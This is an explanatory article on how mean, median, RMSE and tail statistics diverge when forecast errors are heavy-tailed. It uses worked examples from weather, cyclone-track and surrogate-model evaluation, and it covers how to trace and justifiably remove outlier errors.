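# Mean and median error when forecast errors are heavy-tailed

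## Forecast errors, averages and medians

A forecast error is the gap between what a model predicted and what then happened. Each forecast has one error, and people who evaluate a model usually summarize its errors with a single number. This is often the mean, which is the sum of the errors divided by their number, or the median, which is the value that half of the errors fall below. The two are close for many models, but when a model is usually accurate and occasionally badly wrong, the mean can be several times the median. Ranking two models by mean error can then give the opposite order from ranking them by median error.

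### The error of a single forecast

A *forecast* is a statement about a quantity whose value nobody yet knows. The *outcome* is the value that someone later observes or computes. Every six hours the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each active tropical cyclone's centre and the strength of its winds at set times up to five days ahead. After the season its staff compare those forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. The Center's *Forecast Verification* defines the track error as the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

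Both are *absolute errors*, which have a size but no direction. A *signed error* keeps the direction. If the forecast was 100 knots and the storm reached 90, the absolute error is 10 knots and the signed error is either +10 or −10 knots, depending on the order of subtraction. Papers differ on that order. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) subtracts the outcome from the forecast, while *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) does the reverse. The distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions has no sign, but the error along the storm's path can have one. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, measures this error separately, and a negative value means that the forecast storm moved too slowly.

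Signed errors can reveal bias, but they measure accuracy poorly because positive and negative errors cancel. A model that is 10 knots too high half the time and 10 knots too low the other half has an average signed error of zero. Hewamalage and colleagues call this signed average the "mean error". Below, *mean error* instead means the average of the absolute errors, which many papers abbreviate to MAE, and *error* alone means the absolute error.

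The outcome being predicted can be the output of a computer simulation rather than an observation from nature. A *surrogate model* is a fast substitute for a slower simulation. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) covers a common kind, which is trained on examples of the simulator's inputs and outputs and then used in its place. The heart-model surrogates in *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) run in milliseconds, while the full simulation takes minutes. When the outcome is the simulator's own output, a surrogate's error measures how far it is from the simulator and leaves out any fault in the simulator itself.

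An *operational model* is one that an organisation runs routinely to support real decisions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS, its AI system, operationally in February 2025, alongside its older physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has since deployed AI-driven global models.

### From many errors to one number

A model's *error distribution* is how often errors of each size occur in a set of forecasts. The National Hurricane Center publishes the error distributions of its own forecasts as a set of curves. To find what share of its 24-hour track forecasts missed by less than 100 nautical miles, a reader finds 100 on the vertical axis, goes across to the 24-hour curve and then down to a percentage. Each curve uses five years of forecasts because a single year can be unusually easy or hard. Storms in the steady low-latitude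 trade winds, for example, tend to give small errors.

A *percentile* is a point on such a curve. The 95th percentile, or P95, is the error that 95% of forecasts stay below, and the median is the 50th percentile. The cone on hurricane maps also comes from a percentile. The Center draws a circle around each forecast position that would contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years, and the cone encloses the area that the circles sweep out.

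The mean uses the same errors differently. Take five errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 km. The median is the middle one, 2 km. The mean is 20 divided by 5, or 4 km, which is larger than four of the five errors. A third summary, the *root mean squared error* or RMSE, squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

where $e_i$ is the error of forecast $i$ and $n$ is the number of forecasts. For the same five errors it is 5.7 km. Squaring gives the 12 km miss 144 times the weight of the 1 km miss, so the RMSE is never below the mean and moves further above it as the errors become more uneven. Statisticians have argued over squared and absolute errors for some two centuries. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, concludes that neither is inherently better, and that the choice should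 follow from the distribution of the errors.

### One hundred forecasts from two models

Suppose two models each forecast the position of a drifting buoy 100 times. Model A is off by 1 km in 98 forecasts and by 100 km in the other two. Model B is off by 2.5 km in all 100.

Model A's errors add up to 98 + 200 = 298 km, so its mean error is 2.98 km. The 50th and 51st errors in order of size are both 1 km, so its median error is 1 km. The two bad forecasts account for 200 of the 298 km, or 67% of the total. Model B's mean and median errors are both 2.5 km.

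| Summary | Model A | Model B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1 km | 2.5 km | A |
| P95 | 1 km | 2.5 km | A |
| Mean error | 2.98 km | 2.5 km | B |
| RMSE | 14.18 km | 2.5 km | B |
| P99 | 100 km | 2.5 km | B |

Model A has a much lower median error than model B but a higher mean error. Someone who needs a single forecast has a 98% chance of getting a closer one from A. A boat crew that has to travel the full error distance to reach the buoy on each trip does better with B, because over 100 trips the errors add up to 250 km with B and 298 km with A.

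Changing the size of A's two large misses changes its mean error but not its median. If they were 76 km each, the two mean errors would be equal. If they were 1,000 km each, A's mean would rise to 20.98 km and its median would still be 1 km. Even if 49 of the 100 forecasts missed by 100 km, the median would still be 1 km, although the mean would be almost 50 km.

However, the mean does not always favour the steadier model. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar constructed example in which one model errs by 2 every time, while the other errs by 0.5 on 95 forecasts and by 30 on five. The erratic model has a lower median error (0.5 against 2) and a slightly lower mean error (1.975 against 2). Only the RMSE favours the steady model (2 against 6.7).

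Published accuracy figures include both means and medians. For cyclone tracks, *One2N* (2026), which describes an AI weather model, reports median errors, whereas *A Data-Driven Regional Model for Skillful Medium-Range Typhoon Prediction* (2026) reports means, so their figures cannot be compared directly. *One2N* also notes that the median of the forecast-by-forecast differences between two models may not equal the difference between their medians, although for means the two are always equal. If one model's errors on three storms are 1, 2 and 9 km and another's are 2, 9 and 1 km, respectively, both medians are 2 km, but the median difference is 1 km in favour of the first model.

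### Heavy tails

Model A is a toy version of a pattern that statisticians call a *heavy tail*. The tail of an error distribution is its far end, where the large errors lie. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. In an exponential tail, each further step of the same length cuts the remaining share by the same factor. If 10% of errors exceed 10 km, 1% exceed 20 km and 0.1% exceed 30 km, then only one in ten billion exceeds 100 km. A heavy tail could start from the same 10% at 10 km and still leave one error in a thousand above 100 km. (Model A does not strictly qualify, since none of its errors can exceed 100 km.)

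Nair and colleagues contrast human heights with wealth. Most American men are within 10 inches of the average height, while fortunes differ by orders of magnitude. They also warn that "heavy-tailed" means one particular distribution in some fields and any distribution with infinite variance in others.

Extreme values can pull the mean to where few of the data lie. NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates this with 10,000 random numbers from a distribution with very heavy tails on both sides. Their median is about zero and their mean is 3.7, but they range from roughly −29,000 to 89,000. NIST recommends the median as the better guide to a typical value in this case. For skewed data in general, it says there is no obvious answer as to which measure is more meaningful.

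Surrogates can have rare errors of this kind. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compares learned stand-ins for chemical simulations and measures their errors on a logarithmic scale. On every dataset and for every type of model, the largest error was typically between two and more than ten times the 99th percentile. Even the 99th percentile therefore gave little idea of the worst case, although a single maximum is too unstable to prove that the tail is heavy in the strict sense. Pernot and Savin (2018) show in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* that when errors do not follow a bell curve centred on zero, users cannot tell from a method's mean error how large an error to expect.

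### Choosing a forecast and summarising its errors

So far we have taken the forecasts as given and considered only how to summarise their errors. A separate, earlier decision is which single number to forecast while the outcome is still uncertain. People often confuse the two decisions, partly because both involve the words "mean" and "median".

Suppose ten days start with identical weather maps, but eight bring 1 mm of rain and two bring 21 mm. The median is 1 mm and the mean is 5 mm. A model whose only input is the map must give the same forecast on all ten days, whether that is the median, the mean or some other value.

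| Forecast on every day | Mean error | RMSE | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm (median outcome) | 4.0 mm | 8.9 mm | 0 mm |
| 5 mm (mean outcome) | 6.4 mm | 8.0 mm | 4 mm |

The answer depends on the *scoring function*, the rule that turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. If the penalty is the absolute error, 1 mm is the best forecast, because raising it slightly would increase the error on eight days and reduce it on only two. In general, the total absolute error is smallest when as many outcomes lie above the forecast as below it, which defines the median. If the penalty is the squared error, the two wet days count for much more, and the best forecast rises to the mean, where the signed errors sum to zero. The 5 mm forecast also gives the correct total rainfall over the ten days, 50 mm, whereas the 1 mm forecast gives only 10 mm.

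Gneiting uses a simulation to show what can happen when forecasts of one statistic are scored with a function suited to another. A statistician who knows the process behind a volatile asset price forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician does much better on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but slightly worse on absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. This is because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who issues the median has an absolute error of 0.86. The remedy, which *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) also recommends, is to tell forecasters in advance either the scoring function or the statistic they should report.

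The name "mean absolute error" can be confusing, because a model minimizes this error by forecasting the *median* outcome. The word "mean" refers only to averaging the absolute errors across forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues treat the penalty on each forecast and the method of combining the penalties as separate choices.

That later choice can also decide which model wins. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) compared two models that forecast a level the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. One model used the true distribution of outcomes and the other used a distribution that was 15% too narrow. Over 100,000 test sets of four outcomes each, the true model had the lower average penalty, 0.35 against 0.36, but the narrow model did better on about 59% of the test sets and had the lower median penalty. The narrow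 model forecast a lower level, which gave a smaller penalty when none of the outcomes was high, as was often the case with only four. With 28 outcomes per test set, the true model had the lower average penalty and also did better on most test sets. For a 99% level, this took 100 outcomes per test set.

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) takes the opposite position and compares forecasting models mainly by rank, because a single degenerate series can swing an average. I think each position is right for its own case. In the simulation by Corani and colleagues, the rare large penalties occur where the wrong model fails, whereas we may learn little about a model from one degenerate series.

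ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day, or 1,460 times a year. A model with Model A's errors, run that often, would miss by 100 km about 29 times a year, and its users would not know beforehand which forecasts to ignore. The size of those 29 misses would not affect the median error. An organisation that replaced Model B with Model A could therefore truthfully announce a 60% cut in median error while its users' total error rose by 19%. Whether the change helps users depends on how a large miss affects them. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests using the mean error where extreme misses are anomalies that should not dominate the evaluation, and the RMSE where they are operationally dangerous failures.

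## Examining the error distribution and tracing the largest errors

Anyone choosing a measure of accuracy should first plot all the errors and then trace the causes of the largest ones. Plotting needs only a list of the errors, but tracing takes longer because someone has to find out what happened in each case.

### Plots and ratios

A useful first plot is a histogram, which groups the errors into bins and counts them. On ordinary axes, heavy-tailed errors look like a tall spike near zero with nothing after it, because a bar of height 3 is invisible beside a bar of height 5,000. A logarithmic vertical axis makes the short bars visible. It also gives a rough test of how heavy the tail is, since exponential errors form a straight descending line on this plot and heavier tails bend above it. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google DeepMind's weather model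 of that name, plots cyclone errors on both kinds of axis and marks the mean and median on each plot.

Histograms are unreliable in the far tail because the last bins hold few observations or none, and the choice of bins changes the result (Rácz, Ruppert and Filip, 2020, *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*). A plot of each error's size against the share of errors at least that large needs no bins. To make one, an analyst sorts the errors from largest to smallest and uses logarithmic scales on both axes. Among 10,000 errors, the largest goes at a share of 0.0001 and the next at 0.0002.

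If the share of errors larger than $x$ falls as a power of $x$, $x^{-\alpha}$, the points lie on a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes. The exponent $\alpha$ is the *tail index*. With $\alpha = 2$, errors ten times as large are 100 times as rare, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the points curve steeply downwards on the same axes. A sudden drop at one value, which is easy to miss in a histogram, suggests that something capped the errors, such as an instrument at its upper limit.

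The next step is to divide the mean absolute error by the median absolute error. The baseline for this ratio is above 1, because absolute errors are skewed even when the signed errors are normally distributed, as Pernot and Savin noted in 2018. The ratio is 1.18 for normal errors centred on zero and 1.44 for exponential errors.

The next step is to add up the largest 1% of the errors and divide by the total. For normal errors, the largest 1% contribute 3.6% of the total, and for Model A in the previous section they contributed 34%. Pernot and Savin (2020), in *Using the Gini coefficient to characterize the shape*, use a Lorenz curve, which economists use for wealth. It shows the share of the total error that comes from the smallest p% of the errors, for every p. The largest errors can contribute a large share even when the tail is only moderately heavy. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity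 Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), which predicts the number of fungal species in soil, the worst tenth of the samples contributed 39.7% of the total error, compared with 26% for normal errors and 33% for exponential errors.

The last check is a numerical estimate of the tail index, usually with a formula that Hill published in 1975. It takes the $k$ largest errors and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next one down:

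$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\hat{\gamma}}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest error. Suppose the four largest errors are 90, 60, 40 and 30 km and $k$ is 3. The ratios to 30 km are 3, 2 and 1.33, their logarithms average 0.69, and $\hat{\alpha}$ is 1.4. For an exact power law the standard error of $\hat{\gamma}$ is $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.4 here, so three errors say very little.

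If $k$ is too small, the estimate is noisy, and if it is too large, the estimate is likely to be biased (*Regression estimator for the tail index*, 2017). The usual way to choose $k$ is to plot the estimate for every $k$ and look for a level stretch, although there may not be one. Rácz and colleagues tried ten automatic procedures on simulated samples of 10,000 values whose tails were only approximately a power law. When the true $\gamma$ was 1, every procedure was typically off by about 0.2.

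The formula also returns a positive $\hat{\gamma}$ for any data, even data with no power-law tail. Rácz and colleagues therefore advise considering other distributions when $\hat{\gamma}$ is below 0.3, which corresponds to $\hat{\alpha}$ above 3.3. But the formula can also overestimate $\alpha$, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* finds this in simulated data with $\alpha$ just under 2, where the variance is infinite.

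### A robust measure of skewness

Chemist Pascal Pernot condenses the shape of an error distribution into one number, using a statistic that Groeneveld and Meeden proposed in 1984:

$$\beta_{GM} = \frac{\text{mean} - \text{median}}{\text{average distance from the median}}$$

For the errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 km in the previous section, the mean exceeds the median by 2 km and the average distance from the median is 2.4 km, so their ratio, $\beta_{GM}$, is 0.83. It is zero for symmetric distributions and cannot exceed 1, because an outlier increases both the numerator and the denominator. Pernot (2024) explains in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* that the standard measures of skewness are sensitive to outliers and do not exist for some heavy-tailed distributions.

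*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) applies the statistic to squared errors. Normally distributed errors would score about 0.64 when squared. If the score is above 0.8, statistics based on the average squared error may be unreliable. Five of the paper's nine sets of machine-learned chemical and materials predictions scored above 0.8, and the highest scored 0.98. The 0.8 limit does not apply to absolute errors, which are less skewed than squared errors. For example, squaring the five errors above raises their score from 0.83 to 0.96.

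### The gap for lognormal and Pareto errors

For two standard distributions, simple formulas give both the mean-to-median ratio and the share of error from the worst cases.

An error is *lognormal* if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. It can be written as $e^{\mu + \sigma Z}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma$ controls the spread. Half of all $Z$ values are below zero, so the median error is $e^{\mu}$. To find the mean, multiply the bell curve $e^{-z^2/2}$ by $e^{\sigma z}$ and complete the square:

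$$e^{\sigma z - z^2/2} = e^{\sigma^2/2}\, e^{-(z-\sigma)^2/2}$$

The result is the same bell curve, moved to the right by $\sigma$ and multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The mean is therefore $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, and

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The moved curve also gives the share of the total error from the worst fraction $p$ of forecasts. Those are the forecasts with $Z$ above $z_p$, the $(1-p)$ quantile of the standard normal, which is 2.33 for the worst 1%. The area of the moved curve beyond that point is

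$$\text{worst-}p\text{ share} = \Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the mean is 3.1 times the median and the worst 1% of forecasts produce 20% of the total error.

*Pareto* errors follow an exact power law above some minimum $m$, so the share of errors larger than $x$ is $(m/x)^{\alpha}$. Setting this share to one half gives a median of $m \cdot 2^{1/\alpha}$. The mean is $m\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Dividing one by the other,

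$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = \frac{\alpha}{(\alpha-1)\,2^{1/\alpha}}$$

The worst fraction $p$ of errors lie above $m\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. Errors above any threshold are themselves Pareto with that threshold as their minimum, so their average is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the threshold. Multiplying by $p$ and dividing by the overall mean leaves

$$\text{worst-}p\text{ share} = p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

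| Error distribution | Mean ÷ median | Share from worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 1.18 | 3.6% |
| Exponential | 1.44 | 5.6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.65 | 9.2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 3.08 | 20% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 7.39 | 37% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.19 | 4.6% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.41 | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.89 | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 3.37 | 46% |

Error distributions with similar mean-to-median ratios can differ in how much the largest errors contribute to the total. Lognormal errors with $\sigma = 1.5$ and Pareto errors with $\alpha = 1.2$ both have a ratio of a little over 3, but the worst 1% contribute 20% of the total for the lognormal and 46% for the Pareto. Heavy-tailed errors can also have a low ratio. Pareto errors with $\alpha = 3$ have almost the same ratio as normal errors, yet one error in a million is at least 100 times the minimum.

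The two distributions can be hard to tell apart from data. For lognormal errors with $\sigma = 1.5$, the Hill formula gives a $\hat{\gamma}$ of about 0.71 from the worst 10% of a large sample, 0.51 from the worst 1% and 0.42 from the worst 0.1%. The correct value is zero. All three estimates pass the 0.3 rule, and only their steady decline shows that the tail is not a power law.

Very heavy tails also make the share of total error from the worst 1% of forecasts unstable. According to *Quantile Versions of the Lorenz Curve* (2015), the Lorenz curve of Pareto data does not exist when $\alpha$ is 1 or less, and estimates based on it behave erratically when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. The mean and this share can always be computed from a test set, but when $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the sample mean does not converge, however much data one collects.

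### Mixing easy and hard conditions

Errors can have a heavy tail overall even if they have none under any single condition. Suppose 95% of forecasts are for easy days, when errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 km, and 5% are for hard days, when errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 km. On either kind of day alone, the mean error is 1.18 times the median, and the worst 1% of errors contribute 3.6% of the total. For all days together, the ratio is 1.6, and the worst 1%, nearly all from hard days, contribute 15%.

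A continuous range of difficulty can produce a heavy tail in the strict sense, but two conditions cannot, because far enough out only the normal tail of the hard days remains. If the errors are normal but their variance follows an inverse gamma distribution, which allows occasional very large variances, the combined errors exactly follow Student's *t* distribution, which has a power-law tail. Pernot fitted the corresponding curve to the squared errors in the nine chemical and materials datasets, and it matched eight of them very well. The fitted tail indices ran from about 0.8 to 10. Two were below 2, which would make the average squared error infinite, although one of these came from the poor fit. The models' own uncertainty estimates did not vary as this explanation requires, so either the errors were not normal at a given uncertainty or the estimates were wrong.

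The practical response is to split the errors by conditions identifiable before the outcome, such as region, weather regime and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and to repeat the checks in each group. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) provide software that splits the errors of global weather models by country, subregion, income, and land or water. Every AI model they tested was more accurate for some groups than others on all of these attributes.

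*Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, December 2025), by ECMWF staff and a colleague at Uppsala University, makes such a comparison between the centre's learned model, AIFS, and its physics-based model, IFS. It uses forecasts of air temperature two metres above the ground for summer 2025. Averaged over the mid-latitudes of each hemisphere, AIFS had the lower RMSE at every lead time. The paper also calculates each model's RMSE over the season at every grid point, and then the share of points where AIFS was better. It repeats this for land only, terrain below 500 metres, areas with high GDP per person and urban areas, and divides each share by the share for the whole domain. For example, if AIFS were better at 70% of all points and 77% of low-lying ones, the factor for low terrain would be 1.1.

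AIFS won at more than half of the points overall, but its advantage was uneven. In the northern hemisphere it did better against IFS over low terrain, possibly because more weather observations come from there. In the southern hemisphere the difference between land and ocean mattered more. The patterns for wealth and cities were weaker and seemed to follow those for land in general. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues caution that these areas are a small part of the sample. Neither GDP nor urban cover was an input to the model, so leaving a variable out of training does not guarantee equal accuracy across its values. The method ignores the size of each win or loss, so a point where AIFS is slightly worse counts the same as one where it is much worse.

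The effect of terrain on forecast error can also depend on lead time. Lam and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into 32 bands by elevation and compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physics-based forecast in each. GraphCast's relative accuracy tended to fall with elevation at short lead times, and for most variables it was less accurate than ECMWF's forecast at the highest elevations. The effect was less noticeable at five to ten days.

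Splitting errors by lead time alone revealed a different problem in *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations* (Koyuncu, DeVries and colleagues, 2025), which tested a new model, TV-INRs, and two competing models on electricity data at horizons from 96 to 720 time steps.

| Horizon (steps) | TV-INRs, mean squared error | TV-INRs, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 192 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
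| 336 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 720 | 9.52 | 0.54 |

Between the last two horizons, the mean squared error rose more than seventeenfold and the mean error by about a fifth. Histograms showed that the median error stayed fairly stable, while a few extreme outliers appeared at 720 steps. By a rough calculation, both increases would occur if about one predicted value in 1,000 were off by almost 100 units, compared with a mean error of about half a unit. The mean squared error of the two rival models also jumped, to 9.4 and 10.2. When models with different designs all fail at the same horizon, the test data or their scaling should be checked before the models. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* also finds that the size of the largest errors depends mainly on the dataset and much less on the type of model.

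Some studies group errors by the outcome instead. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) compares errors for the coldest and warmest tenths of sea surface temperatures, and for the lowest and highest tenths of sea levels. The RMSE was generally higher at these extremes than over the full sample, and higher for cold water and low sea levels than for warm water and high sea levels. The full-sample RMSE did not show this because most of the sample was not extreme. However, users cannot know in advance that an outcome will fall in one of these groups, and even an ideal forecast will look poor on the days that turned out most unusual.

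### Tracing the worst cases

Once the plots show where the large errors are, the next step is to examine the inputs, the forecast and the recorded outcome for each of the largest few dozen. Large errors have five common explanations.

A large error may come from **faulty reference data** rather than a bad forecast. In *Towards certification*, a 2024 paper on validating surrogate models in the aircraft industry, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues note that machine learning usually treats its data as free of error, even though the data come from wind tunnels and simulations that have errors. They suggest attaching an interval to each value, so that a recorded 0.7 becomes "between 0.69 and 0.71 with 95% probability". An error smaller than the width of that interval may not be real. Larger errors can be checked against a second data source. For sea level, *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for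 Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* reports different errors depending on which of two satellite products serves as the truth, and one of the forecasting models had used one of those products in training.

Relative errors can become enormous when the outcome is close to zero, because the error is divided by the outcome. If the forecast is 0.3 mm of rain and 0.1 mm falls, the relative error is 200%. If 0.001 mm falls, it is 29,900%, although the forecast is no worse for any practical purpose. Logarithms cause a similar problem. If a chemical surrogate predicts an abundance of 10⁻²⁰ and the simulator gives 10⁻³⁰, the surrogate is wrong by ten orders of magnitude about a substance that is practically absent. In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, the worst errors in abundance reached tens of orders of magnitude, yet temperature errors remained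 small. Checking the same cases in the original units shows whether the errors are large for this reason.

Some large errors occur under rare conditions, for which the training data may contain few similar examples. In the fungal study, the tenth of samples with the largest errors had on average 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest. They were also further from the training data in the satellite features that the model used. Both measures are available before the outcome is known, so users could check them to see which predictions to distrust. These errors are part of the model's performance and will recur under the same conditions.

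Some large errors are failures of the model itself. The data are sound and the conditions are familiar, but the forecast is still badly wrong, as when a rollout diverges. The next step is to look for a cause that a further experiment could test. Lam and colleagues suspected that GraphCast did poorly over high ground because it represents the atmosphere at fixed pressure levels, some of which lie below the surface in mountains. They proposed training it on levels that follow the terrain to see whether that fixed the problem.

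When a model produces no forecast for a case, it adds no error to the list. If this tends to happen in difficult cases, the recorded errors will make the model look more accurate than it is, and no plot of them will reveal the problem. The only way to find it is to compare the forecasts with the outcomes the model should have predicted.

### GraphCast's cyclone tracks

Several of these problems arise together in the GraphCast paper. Google DeepMind developed the model on weather data from 1979 to 2017 and kept data from 2018 onward for testing. GraphCast predicts quantities such as wind and pressure at every point of a global grid. It does not identify storms, so a separate program, called a tracker, finds each cyclone in the forecast and follows it.

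Lam and colleagues began with ECMWF's published tracker. Every six forecast hours, it estimates the cyclone's new position from the cyclone's previous motion and the surrounding winds. It then searches within 445 km of that position for a low-pressure point with other features of a cyclone, such as strongly rotating air. ECMWF designed the tracker for HRES, its high-resolution physics-based forecast, which has a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, compared with 0.25 degrees for GraphCast.

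During development, the team tried early versions of their tracker on cyclones from 2016 and 2017, using a GraphCast model they had trained only on data up to 2015. A very small number of outliers dominated the mean track error, and the tracker had caused a sizeable fraction of them. The team wanted to judge the forecasts rather than the tracker, so they decided to report the median, which tracking faults affect less. They made this decision before computing any results for the test years.

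They also repaired the tracker, because some of the faulty tracks had suddenly reversed direction and others had made long jumps. They ruled out turns of more than 90 degrees and tuned the search distances, a limit on jumps and the weight given to the winds. They chose these settings on the same two validation years. For HRES they used ECMWF's archived tracks, so that each model had a tracker that suited it.

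Lost cyclones could also have distorted the comparison. Learned weather models tend to blur their forecasts, which flattens the pressure minimum used to track a cyclone, so they can lose existing cyclones more often than physics-based models do. The comparison included only cases in which both models had a cyclone. Since a lost cyclone usually goes with a large position error, a model that lost more of them would have gained an unfair advantage. Lam and colleagues checked that the two models lost similar numbers, both while tuning the tracker and in the test years 2018 to 2021. Similar numbers make a large distortion less likely, although one model could still have lost harder cyclones than the other.

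The team resampled whole cyclones instead of individual forecasts to estimate how much the results might vary by chance. Forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so treating them as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. In the team's example, cyclone A has errors of 50, 100 and 150 km, B has 300 and 200 km, and C has 100 and 100 km. One random draw of three cyclones, with repeats allowed, might be A, A and B, which gives eight errors with a mean of 137.5 km. Repeating the draw many times shows how far the mean or median moves when the set of storms changes.

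GraphCast and HRES both had many outliers in the test years, and GraphCast's were especially large, but its median track error was lower. In a forecast-by-forecast comparison, GraphCast's median advantage was statistically significant from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead. With the final tracker, the mean showed a similar advantage, which was significant between 2 and 5 days. GraphCast's overall lead therefore does not depend on using the median, but only the median supports the claim of an advantage in the first two days.

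The team had good reason to use the median because it wanted to compare two weather models and had evidence that the tracker, a separate program, was causing many of the outliers. A forecasting office that planned to issue tracks from GraphCast would have less reason to use the median, because the public would receive the tracker's mistakes along with the model's.

### When to remove an outlier

An analyst can legitimately remove an error if there is evidence, apart from its size, that the forecast did not cause it. For example, a log entry might show that a buoy had come loose. If the correct outcome is available, using it is better than deleting the case.

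The same test for faulty records has to apply to every model, and to small errors as well as large ones. Checking only the largest errors will find faults that made a model look bad and miss those that made it look good. The rule should also be set before anyone sees how it changes the ranking, as the GraphCast team did by choosing both the tracker and the median on validation data.

A rare condition or a genuine model failure is never a reason to remove an error if the model will face such cases in use. The number of missing forecasts should appear next to the error figures. If relative errors become extreme because the denominator is close to zero, the solution is to switch all forecasts to another measure, such as error in the original units, rather than drop the affected forecasts.

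Removing the largest errors can still show how much a result depends on a few cases. The fungal study plots the model's fit as more of the worst samples are removed. The curve shows how concentrated the errors are, but only the first point, with nothing removed, measures the model's accuracy, because users cannot discard the worst predictions before they know the outcome. When an analyst removes errors for a good reason, readers need the number removed, the reason for each, and the results with and without them.

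## Matching the summary to the cost of an error

Even after someone has checked every error, different summaries can favour different models. To choose a summary, an evaluator needs to know the *cost function*, which gives the cost of an error of each size to the people who use the forecast.

### Five costs for the same errors

In the first section's buoy example, Model A missed by 1 km on 98 of 100 trips and by 100 km on the other two, while Model B missed by 2.5 km on every trip. Which model has the lower total cost depends on how the cost of a miss changes with its size.

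| Cost of missing by *e* km | Model A | Model B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per km | $2,980 | $2,500 | B |
| $10 per km, up to $500 | $1,980 | $2,500 | A |
| *e*² dollars | $20,098 | $625 | B |
| $1,000 if *e* is above 5 km | $2,000 | $0 | B |
| $1,000 if *e* is above 2 km | $2,000 | $100,000 | A |

If every kilometre costs the same, the total cost is the number of trips times the cost per kilometre times the mean error, whatever the error distribution. For Model A, that is 100 × $10 × 2.98 = $2,980. If the crew can instead abandon a search and drop a new buoy for $500, the mean error overstates the cost of A's two bad misses, and A becomes cheaper.

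If harm grows with the square of the error, A does 32 times as much harm as B, although its mean error is only 19% higher. The RMSE tracks this harm exactly, while the mean and median do not. The mean and median are also unsuitable when harm starts at a threshold. Lowering the tolerance from 5 km to 2 km changes neither of them, but the less harmful model switches from B to A. The exceedance rate, which is the share of errors above the tolerance, shows this switch because it stays at 2% for A and rises from 0% to 100% for B.

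The median describes a typical user's experience. If 1,000 people each check a bus app once and the median error is 2 minutes, half of them see an error above 2 minutes. An operator that pays $5 to each of those 500 people pays $2,500. If it pays only for errors above 10 minutes, or pays for each minute of error, the total can't be calculated from the median alone.

How much an error matters also depends on which quantity people use. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) studied a marketplace where businesses hire field technicians. For the market's total monthly value, the company's own forecasting method ranked second of 19, and no method was significantly better. For the spending of individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. Changes in individual customers' spending largely cancel in the total, which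 moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. A finance department that needs only the total could reasonably keep the method, but an account manager who needs forecasts for individual customers should replace it.

### Finding out what errors cost

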